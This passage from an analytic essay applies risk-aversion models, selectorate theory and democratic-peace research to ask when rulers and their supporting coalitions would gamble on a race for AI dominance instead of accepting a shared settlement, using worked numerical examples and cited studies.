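Fear of defeat brings the ruler's threshold back up to 0.91 only if L is about ten times as large as b, because the citizens' own stakes have roughly that ratio. Compared with the settlement, they would gain 0.69 from victory and lose 6.91 from defeat. If L is a smaller multiple of b, the ruler is bolder than the citizens, even if the ruler personally has much more to lose than to gain.

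Abundance still makes a ruler with private stakes somewhat more cautious. With b at 7 and L at 0, the break-even probability is 0.23 if the world's resources grow tenfold, 0.47 if they grow a thousandfold and 0.64 if they grow a millionfold. But this comparison holds b fixed. If dictating terms to a rich world is more rewarding than dictating them to a poor one, b will rise too, and the ruler may become no more cautious.

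### Different stakes or a love of risk?

The ruler in these examples values wealth on the same curve as the citizens, and so would refuse any gamble over wealth alone that they would refuse. A ruler who loves risk, by contrast, would gamble even with the same stakes as everyone else.

It is hard to tell from a single decision whether a ruler has a taste for risk or expects to gain more from the gamble. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticises scholars who treat a risky choice, such as the British and French intervention at Suez in 1956, as evidence of a taste for risk. Even a risk-averse person takes the option with the higher expected utility, and sometimes that is the uncertain one.

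O'Neill proposes comparing people with one another instead. If two people face the same choice between a gamble and a sure thing, the more risk-averse person needs a higher chance of winning to take the gamble. By this measure, a ruler with a threshold of 0.47 is bolder than citizens with a threshold of 0.91, but the difference could come from the ruler's temperament or from private stakes. We could test this by looking at gambles in which the ruler has no private stake, perhaps an investment in flood defences or a pension fund. A ruler who loves risk should be bold there too. The distinction matters because other people may be able to change what a ruler stands to gain or lose, but they can do little about temperament.

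*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) gives an extreme example of a leader who gains from a gamble because of the stakes alone. The leader cares only about staying in office, and keeps office if more than half of a group of supporters approve of how a dispute turns out. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and a better outcome makes each supporter more likely to approve. With 200 supporters, the paper's formula gives the leader a 24% chance of staying in office after a guaranteed outcome of 0.45. A fifty-fifty gamble between 0.35 and 0.55 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 39%.

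At a sure outcome of 0.55, the leader's chance of survival is already 76%, and a similar gamble would reduce it to 61%. So the same person seeks risk in one position and avoids it in the other. Goemans and Fey report Fearon's view that risk-loving leaders are rare, and reply that it applies only to leaders who seek risk whatever the circumstances. (Leaders who are about to fall are the subject of a later section.)

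### Why money is an unlikely motive

Rulers are usually rich already, and diminishing marginal utility should apply to them as much as to anyone. With the elasticity of marginal utility of 1.61 that Acland and Greenberg estimated, someone a thousand times richer than an ordinary citizen would gain only about 1.5% as much utility as the citizen from a thousandfold increase in wealth. The desire to consume more is therefore a poor explanation for a ruler's gamble on dominance.

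But the same fact weakens the argument for a settlement. A settlement mainly offers abundance, and a ruler who already lives in luxury has less use for that than anyone else. Even a small private payoff of another kind could therefore decide whether the ruler settles or gambles. Defeat may not hurt such a ruler much either. Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, quotes Immanuel Kant's complaint of 1795 that war deprives a ruler of none of the pleasures of the table, the hunt or the court.

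Davis also raises an objection to the idea of political bias. If peace makes a country richer on average than war, the government could choose peace and use part of the surplus to compensate whoever would have profited from fighting. Davis models a government that cares about two groups with logarithmic utility, one that receives the proceeds of war and one that receives the proceeds of peace. If the government can move money between them without loss, it never chooses war, even if it gives the first group a hundred times as much weight as the second. Political bias can lead to war only when some of the money is lost in the transfer or the transfer is politically damaging, though other causes, such as secrecy about a country's strength, can still lead to war.

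In the AI example, if the utility of wealth is logarithmic, a country that had become a thousand times richer could easily afford to compensate the ruler for accepting the settlement. For a ruler with b at 7, L at 0 and an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth 7.30 and the settlement 6.91. An extra 48% of personal wealth under the settlement would close the gap. But with an elasticity above 1, the utility of wealth has an upper limit, which the logarithm lacks, and a ruler who is already close to that limit may be impossible to buy off with any sum.

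Promises to keep a leader in office are no easier to rely on. Davis notes that supporters may make such a promise to a leader who gives up a gamble, but have no reason to honour it once the danger has passed.

So the private payoff that matters is probably something money cannot easily replace, such as power over others, a secure position, rank or a place in history.

### Does the value of power diminish?

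If power has diminishing marginal utility, as money does, a ruler should be fairly content with a settlement that shares it. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose that all the power in a contest between two states is worth 7 to a ruler, none is worth 0, and a settlement leaves each ruler with half. The values of wealth are the same as before.

| How the ruler sees half the power | Value of half | Break-even probability |
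|---|---|---|
| Most of what matters (value rises with the square root of power) | 4.95 | 0.81 |
| Half of what matters (each unit counts equally) | 3.50 | 0.71 |
| Worthless (only supremacy counts) | 0 | 0.47 |

All three rulers want total power equally, but the first needs much better odds than the last to accept the gamble. Whether a ruler gets diminishing returns from power may therefore matter as much as how strongly the ruler wants total power.

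Whether a ruler gains from such a gamble probably depends on the ruler's motive. Additional security should be worth much less once nobody can remove the ruler, but partial security may be worth little before that point. Rank is harder to share, since only one state can be first. A ruler could earn a place in history through a treaty as well as through a victory.

O'Neill doubts that the question always has a clear meaning. Saying that each further unit of something adds less requires equal units. Dollars have them, but there is no obvious sense in which the step from regional power to great power equals the step from great power to dominance. Even where units exist, the answer can depend on which ones are used. O'Neill describes an investor who seems to love risk when a ten-year gamble is expressed as an annual interest rate. When the same gamble is expressed as a final sum of money, the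 same preferences make the investor risk-averse, at least for rates above about 6%.

The last table has this problem because it assumes that "half the power" has a definite meaning. O'Neill offers a test that needs no units. A person chooses between two coin flips, one that wins either both a car and a boat or nothing, and another that wins either the car or the boat. The chance of getting each item is the same in both. A person who prefers the second flip, which guarantees one item, is risk-averse in this sense.

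A ruler could face the same choice with national wealth and dominance as the two prizes. The break-even formula above adds b to the utility of wealth, so it describes a ruler who is indifferent between the two options. A ruler who would be satisfied with either prize gains less from adding dominance to wealth, so he or she needs better odds than the formula gives.

The experimental evidence comes from ordinary people playing for small sums. Some of it suggests that much of what looks like a desire for power is easy to satisfy. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that a large majority of people value the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brings. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate the possible reasons and concluded that most participants wanted control because they disliked interference from others, not because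 they enjoyed power over them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), which reports experiments in France and Japan, found that self-reliance was the only significant motive. If rulers are similar, a settlement that leaves them alone could give them most of what they want, and dominance would add little.

Other experiments isolate power over other people, and the desire for it seems less limited. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) gave pairs of players $12.30 each and let one of them spend up to $2 on the power to change the other's earnings. Spending more bought a wider range of possible changes, and many players bought a wider range than they used. In another version, players could change only their partner's points, which had no cash value, and many paid just as much. This suggests that they valued having the options, whatever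 they meant to do with them. It doesn't show that the value never diminishes, since nobody could spend more than $2.

Research on status also gives little sign that people ever have enough of it. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) concludes that people's well-being and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020) reports that people of higher social class have a stronger desire for wealth and status. Experiments that made people feel higher or lower in class produced the same pattern, so class itself may be part of the cause. But a ruler who has grown attached to high rank also has more to lose from a defeat, which raises L as well as b.

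The best available estimate is that people will pay only a small amount for power. For *Who wants Power?* (2025), Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people in six countries. For each participant, they found two ways of dividing money between a pair of strangers that the participant considered equally good. They then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between the two divisions instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Since the participant didn't mind which division the strangers got, any payment was for the power to choose.

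Of the 1,514 people for whom this procedure worked, 41.4% were willing to pay, and on average they gave up 8.2% of the money they had to spend. Another 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Someone who would give up 8.2% of their entire wealth for power has a b of about 0.09, which lowers the break-even probability only from 0.91 to 0.90. A gamble at even odds is justified only by a b about 70 times as large.

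Rulers may differ a good deal from these participants. The participants who paid most for power also had more favourable views of strong leaders and military rule, and people with a taste for power probably seek office more often than others do. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, also found that the value people place on power depends on how much discretion it gives them, and probably on the setting. The participants had almost no discretion, because they only chose between two divisions of a small sum, whereas AI dominance would give a ruler more discretion than anyone has ever had.

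## Which gains from AI can a small ruling group keep for itself?

Even a dictator depends on people such as generals, police chiefs and party officials, and can more easily gamble on AI dominance if they stand to gain from it. Selectorate theory explains how much rulers must give these people and in what form. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out the theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and expanded it in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

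### What rulers pay their supporters with

The theory has two main quantities. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler. W is the size of the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, S is the number of voters and W is often about half of S. A king might need the support of a dozen nobles out of a hundred.

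Rulers can reward supporters with excludable goods such as bribes, jobs and state-granted monopolies, which they can withhold from everyone else. They can also provide non-excludable goods such as national defence and the rule of law, which reach everyone.

The better choice depends on W, the size of the winning coalition. In an example adapted from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the ruler of a country of 1,000 people has a budget of 1,000. The ruler can spend it all on a non-excludable good worth 10 to each person, or divide it equally among the winning coalition, which gives each member more than 10 only if W is below 100.

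| Size of winning coalition (W) | Each supporter's share of the money | Value of the non-excludable good to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Ten supporters would much rather have the money, even though the good is worth 10,000 to the country. With more than 100 supporters (W > 100), the ruler can please them best by providing the good, which benefits everybody.

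### Why supporters can be cheap

A ruler rarely has to spend the whole budget on supporters, because matching what a rival could offer them is enough. Rivals have trouble making believable offers, since a new ruler will want a coalition of trusted people, which may not include those who switched sides to help. In the theory, a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the number of people eligible to be one.

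The University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) reduce this to simple algebra. Current supporters are sure to keep their places if the ruler survives, while everyone in the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of a place under the rival. With the budget and non-excludable good from the example above, the algebra gives the following results for three kinds of regime.

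| Regime | W | S | Value of the rival's best offer to a supporter | Ruler's spending | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Autocracy with rigged elections | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| Democracy | 501 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the junta, a rival can promise 100 to each member of a new coalition. A current supporter has an even chance of being in it, so the promise is worth 50, and the ruler must pay each of the ten supporters that much. In the autocracy, the chance of a place is 1 in 100, so the same promise is worth only 1. The rival does better by offering the non-excludable good, which is worth 10 to everyone. The ruler matches this by paying ten people 10 each and keeps the other 900. A democratic ruler can match the rival only by providing the good, which uses up the budget.

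Rulers therefore do best when they need the support of only a few people (a small W) from a large group with a formal say in choosing the leader (a large S). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that, in practice, this means universal suffrage with rigged elections.

In their full model, the contest repeats, and a rival can pay defectors a large sum immediately but can offer only a W/S chance of any later payments. Suppose that W is 10, S is 1,000, all rewards are excludable, and supporters value next year's reward at 90% of this year's. By the model's formula, a ruler who pays each supporter about 10 a year can defeat a rival's immediate offer of 100. If supporters value next year's reward at only 50% of this year's, the ruler must pay each of them about 50 a year. The ruler can pay patient supporters less because they value a secure place more.

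### Sorting the gains from AI

The theory suggests that a small coalition will care most about the gains from AI that its members can keep for themselves. The sorting below is illustrative.

| Gain | Comes mainly from | Can a ruler withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute from weaker states | Dominance | Yes |
| Monopoly profits from AI sold abroad | Dominance | Yes |
| Control of the world's computing power | Dominance | Yes |
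| Offices in institutions that the winner controls | Dominance | Yes |
| High national rank | Dominance | Partly, since honours go to a few but anyone can feel proud |
| Medical knowledge | Shared abundance | Hardly, once it is public |
| Cheap goods | Shared abundance | Only by controlling trade or production |
| Safety from war | Shared abundance | No |

A small ruling group can keep others from sharing in most of the gains from dominance, but not in most of the gains from shared abundance. If this were the only consideration, rulers who rely on small coalitions would lean towards a race, and those who rely on large ones would lean towards a settlement.

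But governments can turn a widely available good into a favour. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe Robert Bates's research on African marketing boards, which bought farmers' entire crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. Governments then offered cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to keep production up. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas subsidies could go to the ones the government favoured. A government could do the same with AI by restricting everyone's access to computing power and then exempting friendly firms. It could also publish a medical discovery but ration the treatment. So even if a settlement guarantees a country a share of the new wealth, its citizens may get none of it.

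Dominance may bring benefits that nobody can withhold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues class national security as a non-excludable good, though they note that defence contractors also profit from it. If a lead in AI protected a country from foreign coercion, it would protect the ruler's opponents too. Citizens who fear a rival's dominance could therefore want a lead even if they received none of the tribute.

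### When would a small coalition prefer dominance?

The budget example gives a first answer if we replace its two ways of spending the money with settlement and victory. Suppose that a settlement brings every citizen a non-excludable good worth 10, that victory brings spoils of 1,000 to a winning coalition of W supporters, and that defeat brings nothing. Each supporter's share of the spoils is 1,000/W, so the gamble is as good as the settlement when the chance of winning is W/100. A coalition of 10 would gamble if its chance of winning were just over 10%, a coalition of 50 would want better than even odds, and a coalition of more than 100 would prefer the settlement even to certain victory.

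This calculation counts every unit of wealth equally. With logarithmic utility, the answer depends mainly on who divides the gains from the settlement. Suppose one citizen in 1,000 belongs to the winning coalition and each member is 100 times as rich as the average citizen, so together they own 10% of the country's wealth. As in the earlier example of an AI race, a settlement multiplies national wealth by 1,000, victory multiplies it by 2,000, and defeat leaves it unchanged.

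| Division of the new wealth under a settlement | Division of the new wealth after victory | Supporter's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same shares as today | Same shares as today | 0.91 |
| Equal for all citizens | Equal for all citizens | 0.79 |
| Equal for all citizens | Same shares as today | 0.32 |
| Same shares as today | Equal for all citizens | None (even certain victory is worse) |

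The third row is the dangerous one because supporters would gamble on victory with a one-in-three chance of winning, while most other citizens would want a chance above nine in ten. An equal division would make each supporter about 11 times richer, a utility gain of 2.40, but victory would make them 2,000 times richer, a gain of 7.60. If supporters also lost their privileges in defeat and were left with only average wealth, the chance of victory they require would rise from 0.32 to 0.57.

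Because the coalition is so small, a settlement doesn't have to be very unequal to win over its supporters. If they received 0.44% of the new wealth between them, their threshold would be 0.50. If they received 4.4%, which is less than half of their present share of national wealth, it would be 0.80. A small coalition may therefore accept a settlement if it can distribute a modest part of the gains itself. Foreign negotiators who insist that every citizen benefit equally could make the agreement fairer but also make a race more likely.

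The ruler has a further reason to dislike an equal division. Today, a supporter who loses a place in the coalition falls from 100 times the average wealth to the average, which lowers their logarithmic utility by 4.61. After an equal division of a thousandfold gain, losing that place would lower it by only 0.09. Supporters would then have much less reason to fear a change of ruler, so the ruler could find a settlement threatening even if it made everyone in the coalition richer.

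Supporters don't always share the ruler's preference for a small coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, explain that members of medium-sized coalitions fare worst, because they share excludable goods with many others and the ruler still spends too little to make up for it. They may therefore support a purge they would survive, or reforms that enlarge the coalition. A settlement that benefits everyone should appeal more to them than to the inner circle of a very small coalition.

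### How the winner would govern the losers

So far we have assumed that the spoils of victory have a fixed size. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon 2008), their value depends on how the conqueror would tax and govern the conquered.

In Fearon's model, two states of equal size each produce an income of 1. People can hide their income if taxes are too high, which sets a maximum tax rate. An autocrat taxes at that rate and keeps what is left after paying for the army. Citizens of a democracy tax themselves only to pay for defence. War destroys part of both economies, and the winner takes over the loser's territory. A victorious autocrat taxes both populations. A victorious democracy may give the conquered people equal rights, or it may tax them as an autocrat would and share the revenue among its own citizens. Fearon calls the second kind a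 colonialist democracy.

The table uses values from one of Fearon's examples, with a maximum tax rate of 30% and a war that destroys 5% of income. For simplicity, it leaves out peacetime spending on arms. The last column uses Fearon's utility function, income to the power of 0.32, which is concave but less so than the logarithm.

| Who decides | Income in peace | After victory | After defeat by an autocrat | Break-even probability, linear utility | Break-even probability, concave utility |
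|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Citizen of a colonialist democracy | 1 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Citizen of a democracy that grants equal rights | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | None | None |

Citizens who would grant equal rights to the people they conquer gain no income from conquest, but they may still go to war to avoid the cost of arming against a dangerous neighbour. In this example, a war they were certain to win would be worth fighting if peacetime defence cost them more than 5% of their income.

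The autocrat gains most from victory but also loses everything in defeat. He is slightly bolder than the citizens of a colonialist democracy if utility is linear, but much more cautious if it is concave. Fearon concludes that neither type is always more warlike, and that greater risk aversion tends to favour peace between autocrats.

This caution makes sense only if a defeated autocrat loses office. That might not happen in a race between nuclear powers, if Fearon is right that the winner could not safely invade the loser. If the defeated autocrat in this example kept half of the peacetime revenue, the break-even probability would fall from 0.81 to 0.47. Nuclear weapons might therefore make a ruler bolder in an AI race than in an ordinary war of conquest.

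For AI dominance, the equivalent of Fearon's tax policy is what the leading state would charge others for access to its technology. If a democracy would let everyone use its AI on equal terms, its citizens would gain little from dominance beyond security. If its voters expected to live partly on tribute, a larger winning coalition would only give more people a stake in the race. Making a ruler answer to more citizens therefore protects foreigners only if those citizens object to exploiting them. Fearon notes that Britain and France had democratic institutions at home while they ruled colonies. American opponents of empire argued in the 1890s that the United States could not rule subjects without betraying its constitution, but it still acquired the Philippines and Puerto Rico.

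Fearon also criticises the selectorate theorists for assuming that victory in war has the same value for every type of regime. He adds that their results depend heavily on the assumption that the winning coalition cannot take a disproportionate share of the benefits. This second assumption is doubtful for AI dominance, because a few people could keep many of the gains. It also affects the theory's predictions about which wars leaders fight, which the next section covers.

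### Small coalitions that shared the gains

Several East Asian governments are hard to reconcile with selectorate theory. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that narrow elites ruled South Korea and Taiwan during their decades of rapid growth, yet both governments invested in education and infrastructure that benefited most people. China and Vietnam later combined one-party rule with large reductions in poverty.

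Gallagher and Hanson trace the problem to two assumptions. In the original theory, people outside the selectorate cannot revolt and can hurt a ruler only by working less when taxes are too high. (AI that did most of the work would take away even that power.) A later version allows revolution, but it treats all non-excludable goods as a single package, so a ruler who provides schools and clinics must also provide free speech and a free press. In practice, autocrats often provide some of these goods and withhold others. When Chinese state firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, the authorities often paid striking workers what they were owed and arrested the organisers.

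A ruler could do the same with AI, sharing medical advances and cheap goods while withholding tools that would help opponents organise. A small coalition that fears unrest might therefore agree to share material gains widely, as long as it kept control of communications and surveillance. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that how rulers respond to a threat of revolution also depends partly on where their money comes from.

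In a talk published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita gave two replies to the East Asian cases. The first is that a ruler who expects a mass uprising may do better to enlarge the coalition and provide more non-excludable goods. The second is that coalition size has no significant effect on average growth, but growth varies much more under small coalitions, so a few great successes are unsurprising. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to predict what any particular small coalition would do with the wealth from AI.

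### Counting the coalition

Applying the theory to a real government requires knowing how large W and S are, which is difficult in an autocracy because the people with formal power may not be the ones who matter. The University of Chicago slides give a ruling party's central committee as an example of a winning coalition, drawn from a selectorate of party members. Gallagher and Hanson, writing about China, call the Central Committee the selectorate. They also report a dispute among specialists over whether that view neglects retired party elders and the army. Their later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, questions whether the two concepts are useful where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or make no difference.

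The 2003 book estimated W from general features of political systems, such as how open and competitive the choice of leaders was, and called the measure crude. China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical scores for nearly the whole period covered, although China and Vietnam grew rapidly and North Korea stayed poor.

The measure also overlaps heavily with democracy itself, as Clarke and Stone (2006) found in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* when they re-ran the book's statistical tests. The original tests controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict, so they attributed to W any effect it shared with democracy. When Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole score, most of the main findings disappeared, and the estimated effect of W on government spending went from +2.32 to −4.47. Gallagher and Hanson report that Bueno de Mesquita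 and his co-authors accepted that the book's tests were flawed and produced new ones, which they said supported the theory.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a better measure from expert ratings collected by V-Dem, a research project on democracy. It combines four scores: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming and running a party, and whether heredity, the army or a single party controls the succession. They standardise and average the scores, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) compares the measure with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally did better, even among non-democracies.

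This measure is an improvement, but it still rates how open political competition is rather than counting the people a ruler has to satisfy. In the budget example, a coalition of 10 would gamble on a 10% chance of victory, while a coalition of 100 would not gamble at all. Two closed regimes with coalitions of those sizes could easily have similar scores. The theory can therefore suggest which way a small coalition leans, but nobody can yet use it to calculate a threshold for Beijing or Moscow.

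Even an exact count of a coalition's members would not show what they want. The theory treats them as interchangeable, but Gallagher and Hanson argue that a coalition's make-up matters at least as much as its size. They note that Chinese reformers changed economic policy by promoting provincial officials who benefited from trade and foreign investment, with almost no change in the number of people at the top. A V-Dem policy brief describes research arguing that how long a regime lasts depends on the diversity of its supporters as well as their number. Generals and security chiefs could expect new offices and larger budgets from a race for AI dominance, while officials whose provinces depend on foreign trade could lose heavily. Coalitions of ten generals and of ten such officials would have the same W but might make opposite choices.

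## Do democratic leaders avoid contests they may lose, and spend more on those they enter?

In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) use selectorate theory to argue that leaders with large winning coalitions have too many supporters to buy, so they stay in office by making policies succeed. They predict that such leaders will start only the wars they expect to win and will put more resources into the wars they fight than an autocrat would. Scholars call these predictions selectivity and effort.

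If this pattern holds for AI, a democracy would stay out of a race it expected to lose but race very hard once victory looked likely. The same government could therefore welcome a settlement or compete fiercely, depending on how its leaders judged their odds.

### The reasoning behind the two predictions

Coalition size should affect how much effort a ruler puts into a war. Suppose that extra spending would turn defeat into victory and that victory is worth v to every citizen. The ruler could instead share the budget, R, among the W members of the winning coalition, so these supporters want the money spent on the war only if v is greater than R/W.

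Suppose victory is worth 20 to each citizen in the earlier example of a country with 1,000 people and a budget of 1,000. Ten supporters would each get 100 if the ruler gave them the money, so they would rather lose the war. In a democracy with 501 supporters, each would get about 2, so they would rather win. The preference changes at 50 supporters.

A reputation for fighting hard should also deter attackers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this to explain the democratic peace, the observation that democracies hardly ever fight one another. Each expects the other to fight hard and neither wants to start a war it might lose, so they negotiate.

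How selective leaders are about the contests they enter depends on how much defeat affects their chance of keeping office. In this invented example, each leader values office at 10 and the spoils of victory at 1.

| Leader | Chance of keeping office in peace | Chance after victory | Chance after defeat | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Autocrat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

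For the democrat, peace is worth 7, victory 9 and defeat 2, so a war is worth starting only if the chance of winning is above 5/7. The autocrat risks so little by losing that modest spoils justify a war that will probably end in defeat. (The next section looks at how leaders really fare after they lose.)

### Who wins wars?

The same political scientists tested the theory in 2004 on data for up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They began with two pieces of advice. Sun Tzu, who wrote for a monarch, warned against raising troops a second time for the same war. Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense, said in 1984 that his country should send troops into combat only if it clearly intended to win. The political scientists argued that each man's advice suited the kind of leader he was addressing.

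Their results supported both predictions. Leaders with large coalitions were less willing than others to go to war when they were not overwhelmingly likely to win. They were also selective, though less so, about disputes short of war, such as threats and minor clashes. Leaders with small coalitions were not selective about either. If a war did not end quickly, democracies tried harder than autocracies to win it, and they demobilised much more slowly afterwards. The results barely changed when the theorists allowed for permanent differences between countries.

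A test of whether democratic leaders avoid contests they may lose must take the odds of winning into account. Anderson and Souva (2010), in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, criticise existing tests for not doing this. An accountable leader should start fewer disputes when the odds are poor but not when they are good, so a simple count of disputes could miss the effect.

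Dan Reiter and Allan Stam also predict that democratic leaders avoid wars they may lose, but for partly different reasons. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) explains that elected leaders fear losing office after a defeat, as in selectorate theory, but also have better information. A free press exposes weak plans, and officers promoted on merit can tell a leader unwelcome facts. *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam 2002) found that democracies win about 80% of their wars.

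Democracies might win wars because they choose them carefully or because they fight better. Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, separated these explanations by looking at who started each war. Better fighting should help a democracy in any war, whereas careful choice should help mainly in the wars it starts. Reiter reports that democracies have been more likely to win since 1816, particularly when they attacked first.

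Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, recounted the wars and doubted that they showed much about democracy's effect on winning. Democracies won 23 of the 28 wars since 1815 that involved a democracy and had a winner (82%). In a wider set, the more democratic side won 36 of 51 (71%). But the first count treats the Second World War as a single democratic victory, although Germany defeated France and its democratic allies in 1940 and the Soviet Union was a major member of the alliance that later defeated Germany. In other wars, the democracy was more than twice as strong as its opponent, cared much more about the outcome, or was hardly a democracy. Desch also cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's finding that the stronger side won nearly 71% of wars between states from 1800 to 1998. Military strength therefore seems to predict victory about as well as regime type does.

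Allies may also explain part of democracies' record of winning wars. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies win because they fight alongside larger and more powerful coalitions. Their war aims may also be easier for the victors to share without each gaining less.

Even if the counts are sound, leaders could win most of their wars without insisting on high odds. Suppose that their chances of winning potential wars are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that they fight whenever the chance is above some threshold. Their rate of victory will then be halfway between that threshold and 1. A rate of 82% implies a threshold of 0.64, and a rate of 71% implies 0.42. These thresholds are very rough, since democracies did not choose all of these wars, but both are well below the 0.91 that citizens with logarithmic utility would want before they gambled on AI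 dominance.

Reiter thinks individual wars support the theory more than Desch allows. He re-examined four wars that Desch had used against it (the Russo-Polish War of 1920 and Israel's wars of 1956, 1967 and 1982), and also considered Vietnam. He found that all five decisions to fight were popular and that the political opposition approved of them. Alexander Downes argues that an American president went to war in Vietnam knowing he had little chance of success. Reiter replies that the government was moderately confident, and treats the case as an exception.

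Reiter concedes two weaknesses, and both could matter for AI. Civilian leaders who know little about military affairs may rely uncritically on those who do, as Israel's government did before it invaded Lebanon in 1982. Governments also sometimes plan wars in secret, which prevents the open debate that should improve their judgement.

### Does the theory support its own predictions?

One criticism of the original tests, that they credited coalition size with some of democracy's effects, applies only indirectly to these predictions. When Clarke and Stone corrected 70 estimates in *The Logic of Political Survival* for this error, known as omitted-variable bias, 28 were no longer statistically significant and 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The estimates covered taxes, growth and public goods, including peace, but not which wars leaders choose to fight.

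*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) reports new tests of the theory by its proponents. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

For the United States, it makes little difference whether a large coalition or some other part of democracy makes leaders careful, since the country has both. The question matters more to anyone who hopes that an autocracy will become more cautious if its ruling circle grows.

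In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) object to the theory itself. They built simple models on its core assumptions and found that these models do not clearly predict the democratic peace, or that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods. Both results require additional modelling choices that the core assumptions do not justify. Arena and Nicoletti think such leaders may instead favour club goods, which benefit everyone in a group and nobody outside it. An American president could win an election by rewarding a party's voters, donors and favoured regions, and might use the proceeds of AI in the same way.

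Fearon criticizes the theory for leaving out the possibility that the winning coalition takes a disproportionate share of the spoils. This criticism directly affects the effort prediction. Suppose victory in the 1,000-person country still brings 20 to every citizen, but also brings spoils of 2,000 that the ruler can divide among supporters alone.

| Size of winning coalition (W) | Supporter's share of the budget if the ruler does not spend it on the contest | Value of victory without spoils | Value of victory with spoils |
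|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 220 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 501 | 2 | 20 | 24 |

If there are no spoils, the ten supporters want the ruler to save the money. Adding the spoils makes every coalition want to spend it, and the smallest coalition has by far the most to gain. If rulers can withhold most of the gains from AI dominance, as the earlier sorting suggests, there is no reason to expect autocracies to try less hard than democracies in an AI race.

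### A race without a clear start or finish

Leaders can be selective about contests only if they decide whether to enter them. Governments usually know when they are about to start a war, and the opposition can object. The AI race has no such clear starting point. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of a race to a plan China published in 2017. Later steps included export controls on advanced chips in 2022 and a 2025 action plan that aimed at "global dominance". Any of these could count as the start, and none required the government to ask voters whether they wanted a race.

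The AI race involves no fighting, so it may be more like a dispute short of war than a war. In the 2004 tests, leaders with large coalitions were less selective about such disputes. A democracy might therefore gradually enter a race that it would have refused if it had faced the whole risk at once.

No one knows the odds of winning an AI race either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They warn that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Two leaders who each required a 71% chance of victory could both enter a race, although at least one of them would be overestimating their chances.

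*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes governments and companies that compete for supremacy without a clear idea of what winning would look like. Some American officials have thought of victory as building AGI first. Transformer reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", has described it as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. A country could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

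Reiter describes a similar problem in judging wars. The invasion of Iraq seemed to serve American interests when US forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, but looked like a disaster by 2005. In an AI race, a leader could define victory after seeing the results.

If voters cannot recognise a defeat, they cannot punish it, and the democrat in the first table loses the main reason for caution. If the democrat's chance of keeping office after a defeat is 0.60 instead of 0.20, the break-even probability falls from 0.71 to 0.33, close to the autocrat's 0.29.

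Voters also experience the costs of an AI race differently from those of a war. Reiter cites research showing that support for a war falls as casualties mount and victory becomes less likely, but an AI race has no casualty lists. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Americans in both parties increasingly object to data centres because of lost farmland, pressure on water supplies and rising electricity bills. Those complaints could restrain the race, but they have little to do with who is winning it. Voters have even less evidence for judging the danger of losing control of AI, since a disaster might come without years of smaller losses first.

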